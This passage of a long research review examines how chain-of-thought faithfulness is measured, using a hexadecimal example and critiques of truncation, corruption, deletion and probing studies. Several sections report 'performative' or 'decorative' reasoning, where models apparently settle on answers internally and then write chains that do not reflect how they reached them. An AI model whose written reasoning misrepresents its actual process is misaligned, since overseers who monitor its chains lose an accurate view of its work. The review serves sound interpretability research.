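Shapley values also take a lot of computation. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which assigns them to the mathematical expressions in a chain, notes that the exact calculation requires evaluating every subset. Four steps have 16 subsets, but 50 have more than a quadrillion, so the method uses a sample of subsets instead.

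Simpler models of dependence fail on the example for a different reason. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes earlier units of a chain one at a time and fits linear equations for their effects on later ones. It lists the linear equations and the single removals among its limitations. In this example, removing any one step has no effect. Adding up separate weights can't describe the ideal reader either. If the weights of A1 and A2 add up to 1, and those of B1 and B2 add up to 1, all four add up to 2, but the correct total is 1.

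### Written order and planted errors

Suppose an experimenter truncates the chain after each step and has the ideal reader answer. With the steps in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, v is 0 after A1 and 1 from A2 onwards, so A2 gets all the credit and route B seems to add nothing. If the model had written route B first, B2 would have got all the credit. Truncation shows when the text first contains enough for the answer, so it gives no credit to a second route, even if the reader could have relied on it.

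Bao and colleagues prove a result that explains this. If only the written order is allowed, a step's Shapley-style credit is v for the chain up to and including that step, minus v for the chain before it, which is exactly what truncation measures. They restrict the order because reasoning steps usually depend on earlier ones. None of the four steps here depends on another, so there is little reason to favour the written order. The credit depends heavily on which orders are allowed. If the steps within each route had to stay in order but the two routes could be interleaved, A2 and B2 would get 1/2 each, and A1 and B1 would get 0.

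Another difficulty is that corrupting a step can make it look necessary when it isn't. Suppose the experimenter changes A1 to "The leading digit, 6, takes four bits." Route A now leads to 20, while route B still leads to 19. If the reader chooses between them at random, the probability of 19 falls from 1 to 0.5, although deleting A1 would have left it at 1. The probability falls because the false step supports a different answer.

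Other errors have less effect. If the experimenter changes the decimal number in B1 to 619,430, the new number falls outside the range in B2, so route B gives the ideal reader no answer. The reader then relies on route A, as it would after a deletion. The effect of corrupting a step therefore depends on which false statement replaces it as well as on the step itself.

### A reader who usually knows the answer

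The ideal reader knows nothing beyond the steps, which is unrealistic for a language model. A second hypothetical reader answers 19 from the question alone 90% of the time. It always answers 19 when it has a complete route, and otherwise it still does so 90% of the time.

| Measure | Ideal reader | Reader who is right 90% of the time without the chain |
|---|---|---|
| v with no steps | 0 | 0.9 |
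| v with any one step | 0 | 0.9 |
| v with the full chain | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in v after deleting any one step | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in v after deleting one step from each route | 1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction across routes, full chain | −1 | −0.1 |
| Interaction within a route, full chain | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction within a route, other route disabled | +1 | +0.1 |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The pattern is the same, but the effects are a tenth of the size. Sufficiency becomes misleading because each step by itself now seems to produce the answer 90% of the time. The reader would do equally well with no steps, so the experimenter has to subtract v for the question alone before crediting any step.

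Small effects also take more samples to detect. If an experimenter disables both routes and draws five answers from this reader, there is about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five will be 19 and the experimenter will miss the effect. It takes 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that isn't 19. Nikankin and colleagues avoid most of this problem by keeping only questions that the model usually gets wrong without a chain, so their results don't cover easy questions, where a chain is most likely to be optional.

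### Annotating the premises of a step

To choose which steps to delete together, an experimenter needs to know which steps depend on which. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had language models identify these dependencies. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any were removed.

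Suppose the chain about hexadecimal had a fifth step, "So the number has 19 bits." Steps A1 and A2 together meet the definition of premises for that step, and so do B1 and B2. All four together don't, because any one of them could be removed. An annotator who can record only one set of premises has to leave out one of the two routes to the fifth step.

The omission can affect later measurements. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) attaches one minimal set of supporting steps to each step and to the answer, and counts a model's dependence on anything outside that set as unfaithful. If an annotator attached route A to the answer but the model used only route B, the model would be counted as unfaithful for using reasons it had openly written down. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the shortest path that suffices for the answer and treats the remaining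 steps as redundant. That is reasonable for measuring wasted text, but it would discard half of the four-step chain, including steps that can preserve the answer when another step is deleted.

Mukherjee and colleagues had models identify a step's premises either by naming the whole set at once or by judging each earlier step separately. Separate judgements suit linked premises poorly, since A1 alone does not verify the answer. In practice, though, the models included too many steps. On correct solutions to school maths problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises when it named the whole set, and 89% of the steps it named were right. When it judged steps separately, it found 99%, but only 75% of the steps it chose were right, and it often included steps that mattered only indirectly.

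When naming whole sets of premises, the three strongest models found between 89% and 98% of them across four collections of maths problems. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its premise annotations by hand and disagreed with four.

These maps help find errors. In the corrupted chain, "So the number has 20 bits" follows correctly from a false premise, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error. On incorrect solutions to school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of such errors when it checked each step against the whole chain, and 58% when it first picked out each step's premises and checked the step against those.

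An ordinary map with an arrow from each premise to the conclusion would show four arrows pointing to 19, but not the two routes they form. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several steps together. Here, one arrow would run from A1 and A2 to 19, and another from B1 and B2 to 19, which would show both the linkage within each pair and the convergence of the two pairs on 19.

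Annotators of ordinary arguments have often avoided this grouping. Stab and Gurevych left it out of their essay annotations because the distinction between linked and convergent arguments is often ambiguous, and argued that one can find the groups of premises later. Si and colleagues merged the two categories for a similar reason.

Language models may now be able to add these labels. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels premises as linked or convergent and supplies missing premises. Two annotators scored its output on 42 short textbook arguments. The linked and convergent labels averaged 2.85 out of 3, and the annotators gave the same score 80% of the time. However, the structures the system produced varied considerably between runs, and short textbook arguments are much tidier than long chains of thought.

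*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 kinds of relation between steps in those longer chains. One of them, "support", connects two statements of the same thing when the model derived the later one independently. If "19 bits" had appeared in the chain after each route, this relation would connect the two statements and show that the routes converged. Human annotators agreed closely on the relations in 31 chains, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

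Yet Lee and colleagues also found that measured causal dependencies between steps do not reflect the relations in the text. Overdetermination could account for some of the mismatch. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test for dependence between steps, which removes an earlier sentence, has the model regenerate a later one, and checks whether the later sentence's meaning has changed. The ideal reader would still write "So the number has 19 bits" after losing any one of the four steps, so the test would show no dependence on any of them, even though the text gives all four as reasons.

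### Whose support is it?

Yu and Zenker object that analysts have to judge strength before structure. Measuring v(S) partly answers this objection, because the strengths come from counting the model's answers. Two experimenters who use the same model, prompts and sampling settings should get similar results even if they disagree about how good the argument is.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, did something similar with ordinary arguments. They took 325 claims with exactly two premises each from Stab and Gurevych's essays and measured how well a language model could predict the wording of each claim given both premises, one or neither. One of their measures is the information from both premises together minus the information from each separately. This is the interaction formula with no other premises in S and with log probabilities in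 place of probabilities.

The result was negative on average, at −0.34 bits per token, and positive for only 32% of the claims. Most pairs of premises overlapped more than they complemented each other. Goodall and colleagues also report positive "synergy", but they calculate it by comparing the pair with the more informative premise alone, so it can be positive even when the premises overlap heavily. A premise can also make a claim's wording more predictable without supporting the claim, for example because both are about dancing.

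The main findings had the same direction in three language models, which suggests they aren't due to the quirks of one. But Goodall and colleagues stress that the numbers depend on the model used, and they recommend using the same one throughout a study. The hexadecimal example shows how much the choice of reader can matter. Suppose a third reader can also use the fact that every hexadecimal digit after the first takes four bits, so it can get the answer from A1 alone. The Shapley value of A1 rises from 1/4 to 2/3, that of A2 falls to 0, and those of B1 and B2 fall to 1/6. The interaction between A1 and A2 is now 0 even with route B disabled, although the text hasn't changed and a careful analyst would still call them linked.

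A bad argument can still have a high v(S), because v(S) measures only how reliably the steps lead the model back to its original answer. If that answer was 20, a model that reaches 20 by the same mistake every time will score 1. This is a serious limitation for an argumentation theorist, who wants to know whether the premises support the conclusion. But an experimenter who wants to know how a model uses its own chain needs this measurement, provided that the same model writes and reads the chain. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, a judge reads the chain instead, so the deletions show which steps the judge can do without, and the original model may have needed different ones.

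## Cutting a chain short and putting errors into it

The best-known experiments on whether models use their chains date from 2023. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tampered with chains in four ways:

- **Early answering:** they cut the chain after each sentence, and also before the first one, and had the model answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** a second model wrote a false version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there.
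- **Paraphrasing:** a model that had not seen the question reworded the start of the chain, and the original model continued.
- **Filler:** rows of dots replaced the whole chain.

Their main model had 175 billion parameters and had been trained as a helpful assistant. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is very short by today's standards.

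For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave the same answer as with its full chain, against how much of the chain came before the cut or the mistake. They summarised each plot by the area over the curve. If the answer never changes, the curve stays at 100% and the area is 0. An area of 0.44 means the answer differed about 44% of the time, averaged over the positions tested.

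| Task | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
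| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended on its chain far more for algebra than for easy science questions, which it could answer without one. But a model can depend on a chain without benefiting from it. On LogiQA the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

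Mistakes had a larger effect than cuts on every task. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The planted mistake changes 24% to 20%. The model then calculates 6%, which isn't one of the options, and chooses 4.67%. A cut would only have removed support for 7.2%, whereas the mistake also led the model towards a different answer. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because the model writes new steps after a mistake, and those steps could have led to a different answer even without it.

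Filler did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a chain did not come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, which counts against the idea that the model had hidden useful information in the chain's exact wording. Zaman and Srivastava later reused the filler test but replaced the chain with a single "...", because filler that doesn't repeat gives more reliable measurements.

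Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only the cut before the first sentence. On seven of the eight tasks, having a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. In a separate test on addition, dependence on the chain fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. They describe the larger models' reasoning as less faithful, but they measured dependence, and they acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning.

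### Forced answers from reasoning models

Newer reasoning models write much longer chains, which normally end when the model generates a marker that closes the reasoning. To cut a chain short, an experimenter inserts this marker, followed by the beginning of an answer, and the model completes the answer. This is called forced answering.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* applies it to four reasoning models. Each model wrote three chains for each of 60 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. The analysis covers only the 1,880 of 2,520 chains that ended in the correct answer. The steps are paragraphs, split further at words such as "wait" and "therefore", with very short pieces merged.

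For each chain, the critical prefix k* is the smallest number of opening steps from which the model gives the correct answer when forced. With N steps in the chain,

redundancy = 1 − k*/N

If a chain has 20 steps and the forced answer is first correct after step 5, its redundancy is 75%. As an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini also answered from the same prefixes.

| Model | Problems | Average steps | Median critical prefix | Redundancy, model's own answers | Redundancy, judge's answers |
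|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | School | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Competition | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | School | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Competition | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | School | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | Competition | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | School | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
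| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Competition | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

So on average, between 61% and 93% of a chain's steps could be cut from the end, and in six of the eight rows a single step was enough for at least half the chains. Harder problems needed more steps. Between the easiest and hardest competition problems, the average critical prefix rose from 1.6 steps to 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 1 to 30.5 for Qwen3. Redundancy on the hardest problems was still between 46% and 85%.

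The share of steps needed to recover the answer varied widely between chains. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a question about the domain of log x², although it had already worked out the domain in the first. All 45 steps were needed in a chain about converting between number bases.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* also tries to prove that rewarding only correct answers in training makes excessive reasoning inevitable. In its mathematical model, a solver needs K successful moves. At each step it can attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p, write something idle, or stop. The theorem states that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal if length isn't penalized. This is false as stated, because a solver that keeps attempting moves until it has K successes and then stops will always get the reward, after K/p attempts on average. The proof misses this strategy because it treats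 the number of attempts as independent of whether they succeed, even though elsewhere it lets a solver see its successes. It is still true that such a reward gives a model no reason to avoid idle steps, which is a weaker conclusion.

### The missing zero-step baseline

The critical prefix is at least one step by definition, and *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports no results for answers forced with no steps. A median of one could therefore mean that the first step contained what the model needed, or that the model could answer from the question alone. Lanham and colleagues had already run a no-step baseline in 2023 by cutting the chain before its first sentence.

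One of the paper's cases suggests that the omission matters. In a 141-step chain about seating people around a circular table, the first step only sets up a counting method, yet the judge gives the correct answer from it. The judge must have done the remaining calculation or recalled the answer. Its instructions were to use only the reasoning provided, but its prompt also included the problem, and nothing prevented the judge from solving it.

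Without the baseline, redundancy partly measures the length of the chain. When the critical prefix is one step, a chain of N steps has a redundancy of 1 − 1/N, which is 80% for 5 steps and 98% for 50. This effect of length accounts for much of the gap in redundancy between R1-Distill-7B and QwQ-32B on school maths, where the median prefix was one step for both.

The baseline would also help explain why Qwen3's redundancy is almost 60 points higher with its own answers than with the judge's. The paper attributes this gap to Qwen3 being especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. But Qwen3 may also be better than GPT-4o-mini at solving the problems without a chain, and zero-step results for both models would measure that difference.

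Using the first correct answer adds a further bias, because a lucky guess counts even if the model gets the problem wrong at the next cut. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly at each of 30 cuts would be right at least once 79% of the time if the guesses were independent. Guesses from neighbouring cuts are surely not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Requiring the answer to stay correct at later cuts could have removed most of it.

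In the study, deleting a single step changed the answer in only 80 of 8,507 cases on competition problems and 125 of 3,042 on school problems. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the original model or the judge read the remaining steps.) This check has a different weakness because a finished chain usually states its answer near the end. The judge could answer every QwQ-32B problem tested from the last 5% of the chain alone. If a step is deleted from the middle, the reader can still copy the answer from the end, so the check reveals little about how the model reached it.

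### Where corruption stops mattering

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined corruption with truncation. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. Their measure of confidence is a margin, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one, scaled so that different models are comparable. The effect of corrupting a step is then

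NLDD = 100 × (margin with the clean chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / |margin with the clean chain|

NLDD stands for "normalized logit difference decay". A value of 0 means no effect, 100 means the margin has disappeared, and a negative value means the model became more confident.

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. They conclude that it consistently falls 70–85% of the way through a chain, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. But when they tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, only three of the nine horizons were in that range. The horizon was at step 5 or 6 of 8 in school maths, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and at step 11 or 16 of 16 in logic puzzles about invented creatures. For two models, the horizon in the logic puzzles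 was the final step, so the conclusion about later steps doesn't apply there.

A small NLDD is hard to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the model may not rely on the corrupted step, or the steps before it may already be enough. A large NLDD is also ambiguous. The corrupted step is the last thing the model reads before it answers, and late steps in a maths problem often contain the answer. Corrupting one of these steps can replace the right answer with a wrong one, so the horizon may mark where the chain states its result.

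Google's Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the logic puzzles but had an NLDD of −52.5. Ye and colleagues infer that it had worked out the answers in advance and that its written reasoning interfered. However, a false step can support the right answer. One of their sample corruptions changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". In their sample puzzle, Sam is a zumpus and the question is whether Sam is a wumpus. The correct answer is no, which follows from the corrupted step.

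### Performative reasoning

Forced answering shows what a model answers when interrupted, which may differ from what it would have concluded. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answering with two other ways of reading an answer from an unfinished chain. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity. They also used a monitor, a second language model that read the text so far and named the answer the first model had settled on, or replied "N/A". Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing that confidence.

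They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

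These results come closer to a zero-step baseline. The best probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions better than chance while it was still processing the question. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe showed the model to be over 90% confident from the beginning, but the model went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

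Some of the gap comes from the monitor's caution. It was instructed to treat a review of the options as neutral and to choose "N/A" when in doubt, so a model that had a strong first guess and then honestly checked the alternatives would look performative. Forced answering had problems as well. In two mid-sized models, its accuracy fell during the second half of the chain while the probe's did not, perhaps because the sudden interruption put the models in an unfamiliar situation.

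Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine models on seven benchmarks, one step at a time. They used a "logit lens", which converts activity inside the network into word probabilities, and counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the chain had stated that answer yet. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the roughly 168,000 mismatches they detected, the internal probability barely changed during the step. They call these "confabulated steps" and interpret most of them as text written after the model had settled on an answer.

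Two interventions tested this interpretation. In the first, Li and colleagues cut the chain at a confabulated step and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step of the same chain. But they had picked the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, so we would expect this cut to do better. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points overall and roughly zero on competition maths and graduate science.

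In the second intervention, Li and colleagues replaced a confabulated step with text from another problem's chain and left the rest of the chain in place. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. They conclude that the model was ignoring the confabulated steps. That may be true, but replacing any single step did little damage, as one would expect if the remaining text usually contains another way to the answer.

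Their results on ProsQA, a planning task, show why timing and dependence need separate tests. Models almost never solved it without a chain, and got more than 94% right with one. But the internal signal matched the text on only 4% to 37% of steps, depending on the model. So a model can need its chain even when this measure suggests that it committed to the answer long before the chain stated it.

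### What an early answer leaves open

Truncation shows when the answer becomes available, but it misses a second route to the answer written later, as in the hexadecimal example. To find a second route, an experimenter has to disable the first and keep the later steps.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* comes close to this by testing the end of a chain without its beginning, which works even better than testing the beginning without the end. But the end usually repeats the answer, so this result doesn't show that the end contains an independent route to it. To show that, the experimenter would also have to remove every statement of the answer.

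Truncation also understates the value of checking, especially in a study that keeps only correct chains. If a model has the right answer after 5 steps and writes another 15 to check it, those 15 steps are unnecessary for that answer. But checking might correct the answer when the model's first one is wrong, so the model could be less accurate overall if it never checked.

### Surviving an error

When a model gives its original answer despite a corrupted step, it may have ignored the step, corrected the error, or reached the answer by another route. These explanations have different implications for whether the model used the original step. For example, a model that corrects a false number has processed that number, and probably would have used the true one.

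Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases. They took questions a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, removed everything after it and let the model continue. In 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors led to wrong answers more often on the tasks where it was less accurate.

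The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the school maths errors were numerical and the others were verbal. Jia and Mu therefore tried the missing combinations. Verbal errors still led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time on school maths, while numerical errors did so 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task. The exact rates are less certain, because human annotators reviewed a sample of the BIG-Bench Hard cases that a simple rule had labelled as following the error, and decided that the model had bypassed the error in 40% of them.

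The continuations that survived were much harder to classify. Jia and Mu had a language model label each as a "silent bypass", which carries on with correct reasoning, or a "self-correction", which explicitly points out the error. The share labelled as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the prompt. Two human annotators were far more consistent, agreeing on 97.4% of 500 sampled continuations, and they found more bypasses than the model did with the main prompt.

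Even a reliable label would not show which steps the model used. On school maths, 94.5% of continuations counted as silent bypasses, and Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. But a model that recalculates a number from the question, or from an earlier correct step, also counts as bypassing the error, even if it relied on the original step when that step was correct. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) classifies recoveries by whether the text gives a reasonable argument for the final answer. This identifies corrections that a reader can follow, but not which steps the model used.

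Reasoning models are better at recovering. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tampered with the chains of nine such models at five points in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They added wrong steps and made-up facts, and replaced steps with passages from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated chain. The models still solved most problems in at least five of eight attempts. Early interventions did more harm than late ones. This fits the idea that models fall back on earlier steps, since a late error leaves more of them intact.

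Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait", and irrelevant or misleading text could make a chain more than three times as long. By contrast, von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing the chain so far, while preserving its meaning, made the rest shorter and less accurate. The paraphrases tended to remove expressions of doubt, and the text the models wrote next then contained fewer of them. Lanham and colleagues had found paraphrasing harmless, but their chains were only a few sentences long and came from a model that wasn't trained to reason at length. The wording of a chain can apparently affect whether a model checks its work, even if the wording contains no hidden information about the answer.

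Further interventions can narrow down how a model recovered. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a variant that ends the reasoning immediately after the error, so the model can't write a correction before it answers. Another hides the question, so the model has to answer from the corrupted chain alone. If it still answers correctly, it can't have started again from the question, though it may have used other steps in the chain.

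## Deleting one step at a time in sixteen models

Deleting a step removes support without adding a false claim, so a changed answer is easier to interpret than after a corruption. In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single sentences from the chains of thought of ten models on four tasks. An expanded version, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, covers sixteen models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. The two models labeled DeepSeek-R1 are smaller than the original R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and learned to reason by imitating it.

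The expanded version has six tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, solving school maths problems, sorting news stories into four topics, and answering medical, commonsense and school science questions. Basu and Chakraborty told each model to think step by step, split the reply into sentences and left out chains with fewer than two steps. They then gave the same model edited versions of its chain:

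- In the deletion test, one step is missing. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
- In the keep-one test, only one step remains. Sufficiency is the share of steps that bring back the original answer by themselves.
- In the shuffle test, all the steps remain but in random order. Each chain gets three shuffles.

They combine the first two results in a score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity:

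score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing either of two steps in a six-step chain changes the answer, and one of the six steps is sufficient alone, the score is 2/6 × 5/6 = 0.28. The maximum score of 1 means that every step is necessary and none is sufficient alone, as in the simplest linked argument. But the score is 0 whenever necessity is 0, so it doesn't distinguish the ideal reader with two routes to nineteen, whose sufficiency is 0, from a model that ignores its chain completely, whose sufficiency is 1.

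Basu and Chakraborty also had the models answer 100 questions per task without reasoning, and used the difference in accuracy to define three classes.

| Class | Accuracy gained from the chain | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | over 20 points | over 20% |
| Scaffolding | over 20 points | 20% or less |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less |

The ideal reader falls under "scaffolding", a fair name for a chain that matters as a whole but has no indispensable step. There is no class for a chain with a small gain and high necessity, although Lanham and colleagues found something like it on LogiQA, where the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. The 20-point threshold is also a problem on easy tasks, because a model that gets 85% of questions right without a chain can gain at most 15 points, so its chain can't count as genuine or scaffolding however the model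 uses it.

### Results across the tasks

Most of the well-known models had low necessity. For Claude Opus, it ranged from 1.7% on medical questions to 14.8% on film reviews, with sufficiency between 70% and 94%. GPT-5.4 changed its answer after 0.1% of deletions on both film reviews and medical questions. Kimi-K2.5 had a necessity of 1.4% on school maths but 39% on news topics. The distilled R1 models had very high necessity on school maths, at 91–93%.

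News topics give the widest comparison. The scores below multiply the averages in the other columns.

| Model, news topics | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.0% | 53.1% | 0.00 | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.4% | 55.7% | 0.01 | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.5% | 69.9% | 0.01 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 61.5% | 0.05 | 77.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.15 | 67.2% |
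| Nemotron-Ultra | 75.5% | 31.1% | 0.52 | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 24.7% | 0.57 | 35.6% |
| R1, distilled, 32B | 83.1% | 32.2% | 0.56 | 80.4% |
| R1, distilled, 70B | 84.0% | 20.0% | 0.67 | 78.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write decorative reasoning, and that whether a model does so depends on whether it was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, not on its size. OpenAI used this training for o4-mini, and DeepSeek used it for the original R1. The distilled models learned from R1's chains instead, so their high necessity is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

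Six small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 55% necessity and 14% sufficiency on school maths. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Without the subtraction step, Qwen3-0.6B answered $32, which is what she would earn by selling all 16. This error follows directly from the missing step, so it is better evidence that the model needed the step than a changed answer alone.

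### What low necessity can mean

Claude solved the egg problem in two steps: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remain, and 9 × $2 = $18. The second step depends on the first, yet Claude still answered $18 when either was deleted. This tells us little about whether Claude used the steps, because either one is enough to recover the answer. The first gives the number of eggs, which can be multiplied by the price in the question, and the second states the answer. Claude's eleven-step chain on a medical question also ends by naming the answer, so Claude could copy it from the last step if any other step were deleted.

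Film reviews raise a different problem. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote that the word "slow" emphasises a flaw, that the tone is critical and that the reviewer seems dissatisfied. Each of these reasons supports "negative" by itself. A model that weighed them all would have low necessity and high sufficiency, as would a model that took the answer directly from the review without using these reasons. Basu and Chakraborty call the pattern decorative in both cases.

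They consider that models may have several routes to an answer, and reply that when single steps are sufficient, the model isn't combining steps. This is reasonable for routes made of linked steps, but it doesn't rule out convergent ones. They also point out that shuffling the steps changed GPT-5.4's answers on film reviews only 0.1% of the time, which they think counts against sequential reasoning along several routes. However, a reader that combines premises needs all of them, but not necessarily in sequence. The four steps about hexadecimal, for example, lead to 19 in any order.

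Several linked routes would produce low necessity and low sufficiency, as in the hexadecimal chain. In the first version of the paper, Basu and Chakraborty call this combination a "random guess". None of their results fit this description, but GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 came close on news topics, where almost no step was necessary and only a little over half were sufficient on their own. Their accuracy was above 80% on four topics, so these models clearly weren't guessing. Some of their chains may contain linked routes, but finding them would take a search over sets of steps, like the one in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026).

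Their bound, that necessity is at most 1/k when there are k independent routes, doesn't help here because low necessity is compatible with any number of routes. High necessity is more informative, since a necessity of 84% would allow only one route.

### The question, the parser and the hidden reasoning

In every test, the model that wrote the chain also reads the edited version, which avoids the problem of an outside judge. But the model can still see the original question. The keep-one prompt for film reviews, for example, includes the whole review even though it instructs the model to rely only on the step it is given. GPT-5.4's sufficiency of 95% on medical questions is therefore hard to attribute to the steps, since the model may have answered the question again. The results from the 100 questions without reasoning could have served as a baseline, but Basu and Chakraborty use them to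 sort models into classes and don't subtract them from sufficiency.

High necessity scores also need checking, because errors in extracting answers can inflate them. A program extracts each answer by looking for the last number, option letter or keyword in the reply, and the paper gives no rule for replies where it finds none. With an early version of the program, which looked for topic names in a fixed order, Claude's measured accuracy on news topics was 27% and its necessity was 73%. After Basu and Chakraborty fixed the program, accuracy was 86% and necessity was 3.5%.

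Some of the remaining results look similar. If 76% of a model's replies failed to match its original answer whatever the edited chain contained, because they were unreadable or random, its necessity would be 76%, its sufficiency 24% and its score 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures on news topics are nearly the same, and its accuracy of 36% is much lower than expected for such a capable model. Necessity and sufficiency also add up to about 100% for Kimi-K2.5 on news topics and for Nemotron-Ultra on medical questions, where its accuracy was only 26%.

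Such sums could have an innocent explanation, since every step might be needed for some questions and any single step sufficient for the rest. This is less convincing for Nemotron-Ultra on school maths, where deleting a step changed 89% of answers and shuffling the steps changed 91%. Shuffling removes nothing, so the model could still have copied the result from any step that stated it. Determining what happened would require the raw replies.

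The distilled R1 models were accurate on news topics, so the program could evidently read their original answers. Their necessity of 91–93% on school maths is still surprising, because *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found no critical steps in the original DeepSeek-R1's solutions to such problems, and at most 8.9% in any model's solutions.

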